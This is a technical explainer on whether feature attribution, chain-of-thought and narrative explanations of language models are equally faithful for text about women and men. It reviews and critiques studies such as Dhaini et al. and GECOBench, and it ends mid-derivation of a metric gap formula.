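# Gender bias in explanations of language models, and what it means for the fairness of explanation methods

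## What is an explanation of a language model, and how can gender bias enter it?

An explanation of a language model is an account of why the model produced a particular output, such as why it labelled a comment as abusive or matched a biography to one occupation rather than another. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model, and people affected by a decision may need one to contest it. Gender bias can enter through the model, which may treat women and men differently, and a good explanation should reveal this. Bias can also enter through the explanation itself, which may, for example, be less accurate when the text is about a woman or word the same refusal more harshly for a man.

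Language models work on text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and does arithmetic on these lists. A text classifier takes a text and gives a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". Researchers usually build one by taking a general model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and training it further on labelled examples. A generative language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, gives a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It can also classify text when prompted with a description of the task and a request for a label. Both kinds of model compute their output from millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers which words in the text mattered.

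### Scoring the words

Feature attribution gives each word or other input feature a score for its contribution to the output. Software often shows these scores as coloured highlighting. The methods below are all post-hoc, meaning they run after the model has produced its output and leave the model unchanged.

Here is an invented example, with invented numbers. An occupation classifier reads the biography "She works at a hospital in Leeds" and gives the label "nurse" a probability of 0.80. Occlusion, the simplest attribution method, deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability falls:

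$$\text{score}(w) = f_{\text{nurse}}(x) - f_{\text{nurse}}(x \text{ without } w)$$

where $f_{\text{nurse}}(x)$ is the probability of "nurse" for the text $x$.

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "nurse" | Score of the deleted word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She works at a hospital in Leeds | 0.80 | |
| works at a hospital in Leeds | 0.55 | "she": +0.25 |
| She works at a in Leeds | 0.30 | "hospital": +0.50 |
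| She works at a hospital in | 0.82 | "Leeds": −0.02 |

A positive score means that the word pushed the classifier towards "nurse", a negative score means that it pushed the classifier the other way, and a score near zero means that deleting the word made little difference. This classifier relies on gender, since deleting a pronoun changes the probability by 0.25. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) sets out the method for text, but uses the logarithm of the probability instead of the plain difference used in the example.

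Occlusion gives misleading scores when two words carry the same information. For example, the longer biography "She works at a hospital in Leeds and lives with her dog" might get a probability of 0.82. Deleting either "she" or "her" lowers it to 0.80, because the other pronoun still signals a woman, but deleting both lowers it to 0.55. Each pronoun gets a score of 0.02, so gender seems to matter little, although the two words together account for 0.27. As the table shows, deletion also produces broken sentences unlike the ones the classifier learned from, so the probability may change for reasons that have little to do with the missing word.

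SHAP deals with the overlap. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the words are the players and the probability is the payoff. Start with no words, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the probability rises when a given word arrives. The word's score is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

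$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of words, $S$ is any subset of $F$ without word $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of $F$ in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$.

Take the longer biography, treat the two pronouns as the only features and leave everything else in place. There are then two orders. If "she" arrives first, the probability goes from 0.55 to 0.80, a gain of 0.25; if it arrives after "her", the gain is 0.02. The average is 0.135. "Her" gets the same, and the two scores add up to 0.27, which is the whole effect. (Occlusion, seen this way, only ever looks at the last arrival.)

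Exact SHAP scores take a lot of computation. A 30-word biography has more than a billion subsets of words, so in practice SHAP software uses a sample of them. It also needs a substitute for each absent word, since most models cannot accept text with gaps. Lundberg and Lee average over the values that the missing features might have had. Other substitutes are possible, and they can change the scores.

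Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME repeatedly deletes random words from a text, records the model's output for each altered version, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the words' scores, and the user can limit how many words receive one. The formula describes the model only near that one text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly non-linear even there, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. The pronouns are a small example, since no linear formula can express that either one is enough. LIME is also closely related to SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's fitting procedure returns Shapley values under a particular choice of weights.

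Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. A gradient measures how steeply the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used gradients to map which parts of an image mattered to an image classifier. A word can't change by a tiny amount, so with text the change applies to the numbers in the word's embedding. This gives a gradient for every number, often hundreds per word, and the software has to combine them into one score. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) does this in two ways. The mean keeps a plus or minus sign. The L2 norm, which is the length of the list of gradients treated as a vector, shows how strongly the output responds to the word but not in which direction.

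A variant called gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the input itself. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant between the current input and zero.

Both versions fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both score $x$ at zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 is what took the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen to a pronoun that has helped to push a classifier to near certainty. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from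 a neutral baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ tracks progress along the line. In the one-variable case, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. The scores of all the features add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline, which doesn't correspond to any actual word.

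Occlusion can give "she" a score of 0.02, SHAP 0.135, and a plain gradient something near zero, all for the same prediction by the same classifier. The scores can differ this much without a bug in any of the methods, because the methods measure different things. Anyone who claims that an explanation does or does not show gender bias therefore has to name the method.

### Explanations in sentences

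Chain of thought is the reasoning that a generative language model writes before its answer. Researchers introduced it mainly to improve answers, but it also serves as an explanation because people can read it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) describes the model as first generating a reasoning text $r$ from the input $x$, and then generating the answer from both $x$ and $r$.

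Bias can enter at that second step because the answer still depends directly on the input, so "she" can change the answer without the reasoning showing it. The pronoun can also act earlier, by affecting which facts the reasoning includes. Given the Leeds biography, a model might write that most hospital staff are nurses and that "nurse" is therefore the best guess. This argument is coherent, and it would read the same whether or not the pronoun had changed the answer. A model can also write its reasons after giving the answer, in which case they are a post-hoc explanation and cannot have influenced that answer.

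Explanation narratives are plain-language texts in which a language model retells a technical explanation for a lay reader. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, give the example of a refused loan. A conventional statistical model uses a table of facts about the applicant to estimate a 70% risk of default. SHAP scores how much each fact contributed to that estimate. A language model then receives the top scores and the applicant's profile, and writes an explanation in the style of a letter. It writes that the requested loan term of 48 months is far longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants, that the checking account balance also counted against the applicant, and that the credit history helped.

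Here the language model explains a decision it did not make, and it can introduce a bias that the decision did not have. Gender is a protected attribute, meaning that discrimination law forbids unequal treatment based on it. The lender may have left gender out of the statistical model, in which case SHAP gives it no score. But the language model needs the applicant's profile to write a coherent explanation, and the profile may state the applicant's gender or contain facts that correlate with it.

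### Accurate or merely convincing

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how well it matches the reasons people would give. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping the two strictly apart. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

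Bias makes this conflict worse. If a model guesses "nurse" and the explanation highlights "hospital", a reader will probably accept it, because "hospital" is a sensible reason for the guess. An explanation that highlights "she" looks faulty even when it is correct, because "she" is a bad reason. Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers estimate it indirectly, for example by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the output changes.

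### The gender swap, and three questions to keep apart

The most direct way to check whether gender matters to a model is a gender swap, which changes only the gender signals in a text and compares the results. It needs no explanation method. Suppose that "He works at a hospital in Leeds" gets a probability of 0.40 for "nurse", down from 0.80 with "she". The swap has changed the probability by 0.40, but occlusion gave "she" a score of only 0.25. This is because occlusion compares a woman with a person of unstated gender, while the swap compares a woman with a man. Occlusion on the man's version gives "he" a score of −0.15, and the gap between the two scores is the full 0.40.

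Swapping gender is harder in prose than in a table, where gender is in one column. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, note that the signal may be a pronoun, a noun such as "sister" or "actress", or something clear only from context. If a swap changes the pronouns in a woman's biography but leaves "captain of the women's rugby team" in place, the text still indicates a woman. Most studies also swap only between female and male, so their results leave out everyone else. Van den Bulck and colleagues acknowledge that such two-way splits are a simplification that serves the statistical comparison and doesn't describe how people identify.

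A gender swap helps separate three questions about explanations. The first is whether an explanation reveals the model's gender bias, for example by giving "she" a high score or by mentioning the bias in a chain of thought. The second is whether explanations are equally good for each gender. Dhaini and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that makes the same mistake about a woman and a man with identical symptoms. The explanation for the woman exposes the error, while the explanation for the man highlights convincing symptoms and leads the doctor to trust the wrong diagnosis. The third is whether the wording or content of an explanation changes with gender, as when a narrative takes a gloomier tone towards one group. An explanation disparity is a systematic difference between groups in either the quality or the content of explanations.

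A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. Suppose a tool ranks "hospital" first in every biography and never gives a pronoun a score. Its explanations are the same for women and men and about equally inaccurate, so a check for disparities finds none, but the explanations don't reveal the gap of 0.40. Suppose another tool correctly gives "she" a high score in women's biographies, but in men's biographies gives the high score to "Leeds", which barely affects the classifier's output. An auditor who reads the women's explanations will discover the bias, but the men will get false reasons for the classifier's decisions.

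A classifier whose probabilities do not change at all when a person's gender is swapped has no such bias for an explanation to reveal, and its attribution scores may be accurate for everyone. But a language model that turns those scores into narratives could still describe a woman's hospital work as caring and a man's as skilled.

A difference in content is not always a fault either. In the original classifier, "she" raises the score for "nurse" and "he" lowers it. Faithful explanations of the woman's and the man's results have to show this difference, so if the two explanations matched, they would look fairer but at least one would be wrong.

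## Are explanations equally good for sentences about women and about men?

Explanations are often better for one gender than for the other, at least in the small language models researchers have tested, but neither gender consistently gets the better ones. The first measurements came from two 2022 audits of models that use tables of facts about people instead of text.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) checked how often LIME's linear formula made the same prediction as the model it was explaining. For a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, the rate of agreement differed by 20.6 percentage points between women and men. For logistic regression, a simpler model that is itself close to linear, the gap was 2.4 points. When the models predicted death in intensive care from hospital data, the gap was below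 2 points for both. SHAP showed no gap, but only because its scores always add up to the model's output. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short, gaps appeared. They also simulated a law-school admissions officer who relies on such explanations, and estimated that unequal accuracy alone could cause over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. This estimate is rough because they based the officer's behaviour on user studies of a different task.

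In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) also measured whether explanations stay the same when the input changes slightly or the software runs twice, and how many features they involve. Two of their three datasets compared women with men, and the third compared racial groups. They found a statistically significant gap in 30 of 162 combinations of method, metric, model and dataset (18.5%), where about eight would be expected by chance. They don't treat every gap as a fault. If a model uses more features for one group, an accurate explanation for that group will be longer.

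### Moving the test to text

Dhaini and colleagues applied this approach to language models. They tested six attribution methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, a version of each that multiplies the scores by the input, LIME and SHAP. The five models were TinyBERT (14 million parameters, or adjustable numbers), BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa-large (355 million) and FairBERTa. Meta trained FairBERTa on text in which it had replaced many gendered words with neutral ones, such as "she" with "they".

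For a clean comparison, the sentences about a woman and about a man should differ only in gender, and the task should depend on gender so that the classifier has to use it. Two of the four datasets are variants of GECO, which contains 1,610 such pairs. One pair is "She is cynically false about her childhood" and "He is cynically false about his childhood". In GECO-ALL, every gendered word changes and the classifier predicts the gender of the whole sentence. In GECO-SUBJ, only the subject changes ("She takes her to a hospital", "He takes her to a hospital") and the classifier predicts the subject's gender.

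Dhaini and colleagues produced the third dataset, Stereotypes, by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 1,675 pairs. The classifier decides whether a sentence expresses a recognised stereotype. "As a woman CFO, she cut budgets ruthlessly" counts as one, but the same sentence about a man does not. The fourth dataset is COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants that the team turned into strings such as "0 priors, score factor 0, under 45, other race, female". The task is to predict reoffending. COMPAS has no pairs, and the records of its 4,997 men and 1,175 women may differ in ways other than gender, so a gap in explanation quality between them may have nothing to do with gender itself.

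The team trained each model five times on each dataset, using 80% of the data, and generated explanations for the other 20%.

### Seven grades for an explanation

Four of the seven metrics estimate faithfulness by damaging the text and watching the prediction. Comprehensiveness, which comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, measures how far the probability falls when the top-scoring words disappear:

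$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_j(x) - f_j(x \setminus r)$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the probability of the correct label $j$ for the full text $x$, and $r$ is the set of top-scoring words. A large drop means that the explanation gave high scores to words the prediction depended on.

In the earlier example, "She works at a hospital in Leeds", the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.80. One explanation might rank "hospital" first and "she" second. Deleting "hospital" lowers the probability to 0.30, a drop of 0.50, and deleting both words might lower it to 0.20, a drop of 0.60. The explanation's comprehensiveness is the average of these drops, 0.55. A worse explanation might rank "Leeds" first and "she" second. Deleting "Leeds" raises the probability to 0.82, which counts as a drop of −0.02, and deleting both words might lower it to 0.57, a drop of 0.23. The comprehensiveness of this explanation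 is about 0.11.

The software that Dhaini and colleagues used deletes every token that scores above a cut-off, and averages the results over ten cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0. The number of deleted tokens can therefore differ between two explanations. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) instead deletes fixed shares of the tokens, from the top 1% to the top 50%.

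Sufficiency works the other way round and keeps only the top-scoring words:

$$\text{sufficiency} = f_j(x) - f_j(r)$$

If "hospital" alone gives 0.50 and "she" with "hospital" gives 0.76, the drops are 0.30 and 0.04, and the average is 0.17. Lower is better, because a small drop means the highlighted words were nearly enough to produce the original score.

Like occlusion, both metrics give the model broken sentences. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed softer versions that keep every token but randomly set some of the numbers in its embedding to zero. If a token has an importance score $s$ between 0 and 1, each of its numbers survives with probability $s$ in the test of sufficiency and $1-s$ in the test of comprehensiveness. With $X$ as the original text, $X'$ as the masked one and $y$ as the correct label, the two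 scores are:

$$\text{soft comprehensiveness} = \max\bigl(0,\; p(y|X) - p(y|X')\bigr)$$

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p(y|X) - p(y|X')\bigr)$$

Two metrics describe how simple an explanation is. Sparsity is the share of words whose score is at least 0.1 in absolute value, so (despite the name) a lower number means a shorter explanation. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how far the total score is concentrated on a few words:

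$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{|s_{(k)}|}{\lVert s\rVert_1}\cdot\frac{n-k+0.5}{n}$$

The $n$ scores are sorted from smallest to largest absolute value, and $\lVert s\rVert_1$ is the sum of those absolute values. For seven words, the index is 0 if all the scores are equal and 6/7, or about 0.86, if only one score is nonzero.

The last metric, sensitivity, is the largest relative change in the explanation $\Phi$ when the input $x$ moves to some nearby point $y$, at most a distance $r$ away:

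$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_{\lVert x-y\rVert \le r} \frac{\lVert \Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x)\rVert}{\lVert \Phi(f,x)\rVert}$$

It is impossible to test every nearby point, so the team approximated the true maximum by moving the input in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error.

### How often the grades differed

For each run, method and metric, Dhaini and colleagues compared the scores of sentences about women with those of sentences about men. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether a randomly chosen score from the men's sentences is as likely to be above a randomly chosen score from the women's as below it, and counted a difference as significant at $p \le 0.05$. They measured the size of the difference with Cohen's $d$, which is the men's average minus the women's, divided by the typical spread of scores within a gender.

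Of 5,040 such comparisons, they report a significant difference in 3,647 (72.4%), and in 2,761 (54.8%) a significant difference with a $d$ of at least 0.2 in either direction. The total includes 840 comparisons from a side experiment with models trained from scratch on GECO. (The counts in the paper's tables add up to slightly less than the headline figure, 3,515, or about 70%.)

Every attribution method often explained sentences about women and sentences about men unequally well. The share of cases with a significant difference of at least 0.2 was 60% for integrated gradients times input, 59% for SHAP, 57% for LIME, about 51% for plain gradients and for gradient times input, and 49% for integrated gradients. These shares differ by at most 11 points, which gives little reason to choose one method over another.

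Datasets and metrics made a bigger difference. These are the shares of runs with a significant gap of any size, worked out from the counts that Dhaini and colleagues report:

| Metric | GECO (both variants) | Stereotypes | COMPAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency | 98% | 17% | 40% |
| Gini index | 70% | 68% | 65% |
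| Sparsity | 49% | 40% | 57% |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 53% | 55% |

Gaps are most common on GECO, where the task is to identify gender. They occur there even though most of the classifiers are almost equally accurate for both genders. BERT, for example, correctly labels 99.6% of the sentences about men in GECO-ALL and 99.1% of those about women.

The choice of metric strongly affects whether an audit finds a gap. On Stereotypes, for the same explanations of the same models, an audit using only the soft metrics would find a gap in one run out of six, while an audit using the original versions would find a gap in seven runs out of ten.

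Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models may be less prone to these gaps. Across all four datasets, 75% of TinyBERT's runs show a significant gap, compared with 59% of RoBERTa-large's. But much of that difference comes from COMPAS, where RoBERTa-large seems to have learned nothing. Its true positive rate is 0 and its true negative rate is 1, as happens when a classifier gives every defendant the same label, which leaves very little to explain. Without COMPAS, RoBERTa-large's share is 69%, almost the same as the 70% for BERT, which is less than half its size. FairBERTa, which is smaller still, has the lowest share at 64%.

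The methods differ clearly on RoBERTa-large. On GECO, explanations for sentences about women and about men differed in Gini index or sparsity in only 8 of 80 runs with the four gradient methods, but in 39 of 40 runs with LIME and SHAP.

### Which gender gets the better explanations

The percentages above count gaps in both directions. The next table gives the average $d$ for the comprehensiveness of SHAP explanations in four of the five models. Each average covers only the runs with a significant difference, which is all five in most cells but one for FairBERTa on COMPAS. A minus sign means the explanations for sentences about women scored higher, which is better.

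| Model | GECO-ALL | GECO-SUBJ | Stereotypes | COMPAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyBERT | −1.11 | −0.70 | −0.40 | +0.69 |
| BERT | −1.42 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| GPT-2 | −0.64 | −1.02 | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| FairBERTa | −1.52 | −0.55 | −0.29 | −0.37 |

Explanations here are mostly better for sentences about women than for sentences about men. The exceptions follow no obvious pattern. Explanations are better for sentences about men with TinyBERT on COMPAS and with BERT on Stereotypes.

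Changing the explanation method can also reverse the direction of the gap. For GPT-2 on Stereotypes, comprehensiveness is higher for sentences about men with plain gradients ($d$ = 0.28) but higher for sentences about women with SHAP. Retraining the same model can also reverse the gap. For GPT-2 with plain gradients on GECO-ALL, all five runs show a significant gap in comprehensiveness, with an average $d$ of −0.52 and a standard deviation of 3.28. The standard deviation could not be that large if all five values were negative, so comprehensiveness must have been higher for sentences about men in some runs and for sentences about women in others.

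The other metrics are harder to read because the column headings in the appendix's GECO tables are in the wrong order. The counts match the main results only if the headings are reordered. With that correction, sensitivity on GECO-ALL, where higher values mean less stable explanations, is higher for sentences about men with BERT ($d$ around 1.0) and for sentences about women with TinyBERT ($d$ around −1.2).

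After the same correction, RoBERTa-large has conflicting results for plain gradients on GECO-ALL. Women's sentences have higher comprehensiveness ($d$ = −1.25), which suggests better explanations, but also higher sufficiency ($d$ = −1.12), which suggests worse ones. They lose more probability than men's sentences both when the highlighted words are removed and when all the other words are removed. This would happen if the classifier defaulted to "male" whenever words were missing, however good the highlights were, so the two results need not have much to do with explanation quality.

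Dhaini and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether higher or lower scores are better on two metrics. They state that lower soft sufficiency is better, but their formula subtracts the drop from 1, so a smaller drop gives a higher score and higher should be better. Carton and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, reverse the ordinary sufficiency score in the same way and say explicitly that higher is better. Men's sentences have the higher soft sufficiency on GECO, so the direction determines which gender's explanations are rated better. For sensitivity, the main text lists higher as better, while the appendix correctly treats lower as better.

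### How strong the statistics are

A $d$ of 0.2 is small by the usual convention. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's score is higher than a randomly chosen woman's 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Nobody would notice this gap by looking at individual explanations. Many of the GECO gaps are much larger, though, and a $d$ of 1 corresponds to 76%. The 54.8% figure includes both small and large gaps.

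Even a small gap can be statistically significant, because the GECO test sets contain about 320 sentences per gender, enough for a difference of roughly 0.16 standard deviations to reach $p \le 0.05$. Dai and colleagues used the same test on only five averages per group, one from each run, so a gap was significant only if nearly all of one group's averages lay above the other's. Comparing the 72.4% with their 18.5% therefore doesn't show that explanations of language models are four times as unequal.

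The Mann-Whitney test treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, although GECO and Stereotypes consist of matched pairs. Suppose that comprehensiveness varies from 0.1 to 0.9 between sentences, and that the man's version of each sentence scores 0.02 higher than the woman's. A test on the differences within pairs would easily detect this gap, but the Mann-Whitney test would probably miss it because scores vary so much more between sentences. So the study may well have missed small but consistent gaps on the paired datasets. A paired test would also have addressed the more natural question of how the explanation of a particular sentence changes when only the gender changes.

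Neither the paper nor its appendix describes a correction for multiple testing. With 5,040 tests at the 5% level, about 252 would be significant by chance even if there were no gaps. That is far fewer than the 3,647 found, so the overall finding holds, but a single cell in the tables with one or two significant runs out of five is weak evidence. Van den Bulck and colleagues do correct for the number of comparisons in their work on explanation narratives.

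The 5,040 results are also far from independent, since they reuse the same sentences and models, and several metrics are closely related. On Stereotypes, the effect sizes for TinyBERT and FairBERTa are identical across the five runs to two decimal places on every metric except sensitivity. Each model's five training runs seem to have produced the same classifier, in which case the study counted one result as five.

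The faithfulness metrics may not measure faithfulness. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that comprehensiveness can rise sharply while the model's accuracy stays the same. On one dataset, they raised the score of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65 by changing how the system responds to texts with missing words. Random highlights explain nothing, so a high score can come entirely from how the system responds to incomplete texts. If a classifier responds differently to incomplete texts about women and about men, comprehensiveness will differ by gender.

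Explanations of small classifiers frequently get different scores for women and men on these tests, but these problems undermine the stronger claim that explanations are less truthful for one gender.

### Larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a model as large as Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. RoBERTa-large, the biggest model in the study, has 355 million. Llama 3.3 also generates text, whereas all the classifiers above choose between two labels.

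The closest studies of larger models don't measure whether explanations are equally accurate for sentences about women and about men. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, but compared the wording of the reasons the models write, not the accuracy of word scores. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) reports word scores for GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 on a question about the meaning of life and two variants, one asking for the perspective of men and one for that of women. With GPT-3.5, "women" tended to get a higher score than "men". Three prompts are too few for a general conclusion, and the higher score could accurately reflect how GPT-3.5 used the word.

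## Does the gap come from the explanation method, the model or the data?

The explanation method, the model and the data can all produce gaps, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in language models. Dhaini and colleagues attribute the gaps mostly to the explanation methods, because the gaps remain in classifiers that were never trained on biased text. But many of the gaps on GECO, the dataset where they are most common, could come from the metrics. If a classifier favours "male" on text without gendered words, the metrics give two equally correct explanations very different scores.

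### Sentences with a known answer

Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) created the GECO dataset in *GECOBench* to check whether explanations highlight the right words. They collected sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular old novels and kept those with a human subject and at most 30 tokens. Four annotators marked the gendered words by hand, after an attempt to automate this with GPT-4 gave inconsistent results.

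Each of the 1,610 sentences has a female, a male and a non-binary version. "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle" and "They touch the heart of their Parent's Sibling". In GECO-SUBJ, where only the words for the subject change, the man touches the heart of his aunt. (The data files described in the appendix contain only the female and male versions, so the experiments seem to compare just those two.)

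Everything else in the sentence stays the same, so only the changed words carry information about the label. A good explanation, by this standard, gives its scores to those words. Mass accuracy is the share of the total score that they receive:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j h_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of tokens, and $s_j$ is the score of token $j$, rescaled so that no score is negative and the scores add up to 1. The value of $h_j$ is 1 if token $j$ belongs to a changed word and 0 otherwise.

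Wilming and colleagues give an example with four tokens, of which the first two are gendered, so $h = (1, 1, 0, 0)$. If an explanation assigns the scores $(0.9, 0, 0, 0.1)$, its mass accuracy is $0.9 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. The metric is designed not to penalize the zero score on the second gendered token, since a classifier may need only one of the two words. Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.1 would reduce mass accuracy to 0.1.

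The team then trained four versions of BERT on GECO. Google had already trained BERT on a large body of general text, a step called pre-training, and the four versions kept different amounts of what BERT had learned from that text. A fifth, much smaller classifier started from random numbers and learned only from GECO, so it could not have learned stereotypes from other text. In the table, "attention layers" are the parts of the model that combine information from different words, and the learning rate sets how much the model's numbers change at each training step.

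| Classifier | What training on GECO changed | Learning rate | Accuracy, GECO-ALL | Accuracy, GECO-SUBJ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | New output layer only | 0.01 | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT | New output layer, new embeddings | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT | New output layer, adjusted embeddings | 0.01 | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT | New output layer, adjusted embeddings and attention layers | 0.000005 | 99.7% | 98.8% |
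| Small classifier | Everything, from scratch | 0.01 | 99.5% | 85.1% |

Integrated gradients had the highest mass accuracy on every version of BERT. On GECO-ALL, explanations were more accurate for the two versions that changed the embeddings but not the attention layers than for the other two. Almost all methods were even more accurate on the small classifier. Most scores on GECO-SUBJ stayed below 0.25, partly because fewer words count as correct in that dataset. A random explanation of the sentence about the aunt would average 3/7, or 0.43, when three of its seven words count as correct, and 0.29 when two do.

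Wilming and colleagues attribute the gap to gender bias in BERT's embeddings. On GECO-ALL, the classifiers are about equally accurate, and changing the embeddings is enough to move the scores towards the gendered words. They think the original embeddings carry associations from pre-training, such as a link between "kitchen" and women, and that these draw some of the score away from "she".

This is plausible, but the results have other possible explanations. If the attention layers stay fixed, the classifier has to store what it learns about gender in the embeddings of words such as "she". That alone could raise those words' scores, even if the original embeddings had no bias. The version that adjusted everything used a learning rate 2,000 times smaller than the version that adjusted only the embeddings and output layer, so its embeddings may have barely changed. The small classifier also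 differs from BERT in size as well as training data, with one attention layer instead of twelve and much shorter embeddings. Repeating the study with a label that has no social meaning, such as past or present tense, would show whether gender bias contributes to the gap.

Another limitation of mass accuracy is that it measures whether the highlighted words are associated with the label in the data, not whether the classifier used them. Wilming and colleagues call this a data-centric notion of correctness. In one of their examples, a woman prepares dinner in the kitchen while a man fixes the car. If a biased classifier uses "kitchen" to label the sentence female, a faithful explanation has to highlight "kitchen", which lowers its mass accuracy. A low score can therefore come from either a poor explanation or a faithful explanation of a biased classifier. The highest mass accuracy in the benchmark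 comes from a baseline that doesn't use the classifier and scores each word by how strongly its presence varies with the label.

GECOBench therefore links pre-training to which words are highlighted, but it doesn't show whether explanations are better for female or male sentences, because it doesn't report mass accuracy separately for the two.

### Taking away the pre-training

Dhaini and colleagues tested more directly whether pre-training causes the gaps between women and men. They started BERT and GPT-2 from random weights, trained them only on GECO-ALL or GECO-SUBJ, and repeated the evaluation with all six attribution methods and all seven metrics. The next table sums the counts they report for the two GECO variants, with 420 comparisons in each cell.

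| Model | Significant gaps with pre-training | Significant gaps without pre-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 343 (82%) | 343 (82%) |
| GPT-2 | 363 (86%) | 353 (84%) |

Removing the pre-training barely changed how often gaps occurred. In both experiments, explanations of sentences about women tended to have higher soft comprehensiveness, and explanations of sentences about men tended to have higher soft sufficiency.

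GECO is also free of bias in one specific sense. Dhaini and colleagues point out that the two sentences in a pair are identical once the gendered words are masked, so the rest of the text gives no clue to the label. They reason that if neither the pre-training nor the dataset is biased, the explanation methods must be involved. Their introduction describes the bias as "mainly influenced by the explanation methods", but their results section says only that the methods can contribute.

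The experiment shows that gaps can arise without biased pre-training, but not that the explanation methods cause them, because a classifier trained on perfectly balanced data can still treat its two labels differently. Dhaini and colleagues' results suggest that the gaps come from the classifier. They found that for a given model, different explanation methods often have better faithfulness scores for the same gender, and concluded that the model influences which gender scores better more than the method does. If LIME, for example, were worse at explaining sentences about women, we would expect its scores to be better for men whatever the model.

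### Unequal scores for equally good explanations

The following calculation isn't in Dhaini and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their set-up. One pair of GECO sentences has a version about a woman and her aunt and a version about a man and his uncle. If both explanations are perfect, meaning they highlight exactly the gendered words, then deleting those words to compute comprehensiveness leaves the same neutral text, "touches the heart of", in both versions.

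Let $q$ be the probability of "male" that the classifier gives to this neutral text. The probability of "female" is then $1-q$. Let $p_F$ be the probability of "female" for the original female sentence, and $p_M$ the probability of "male" for the original male sentence. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability, so the two scores are:

$$\text{comp}_F = p_F - (1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{comp}_M = p_M - q$$

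Subtracting one from the other gives the gap:

$$\text{comp}_F - \text{comp}_M = (p_F - p_M) + (2q - 1)$$

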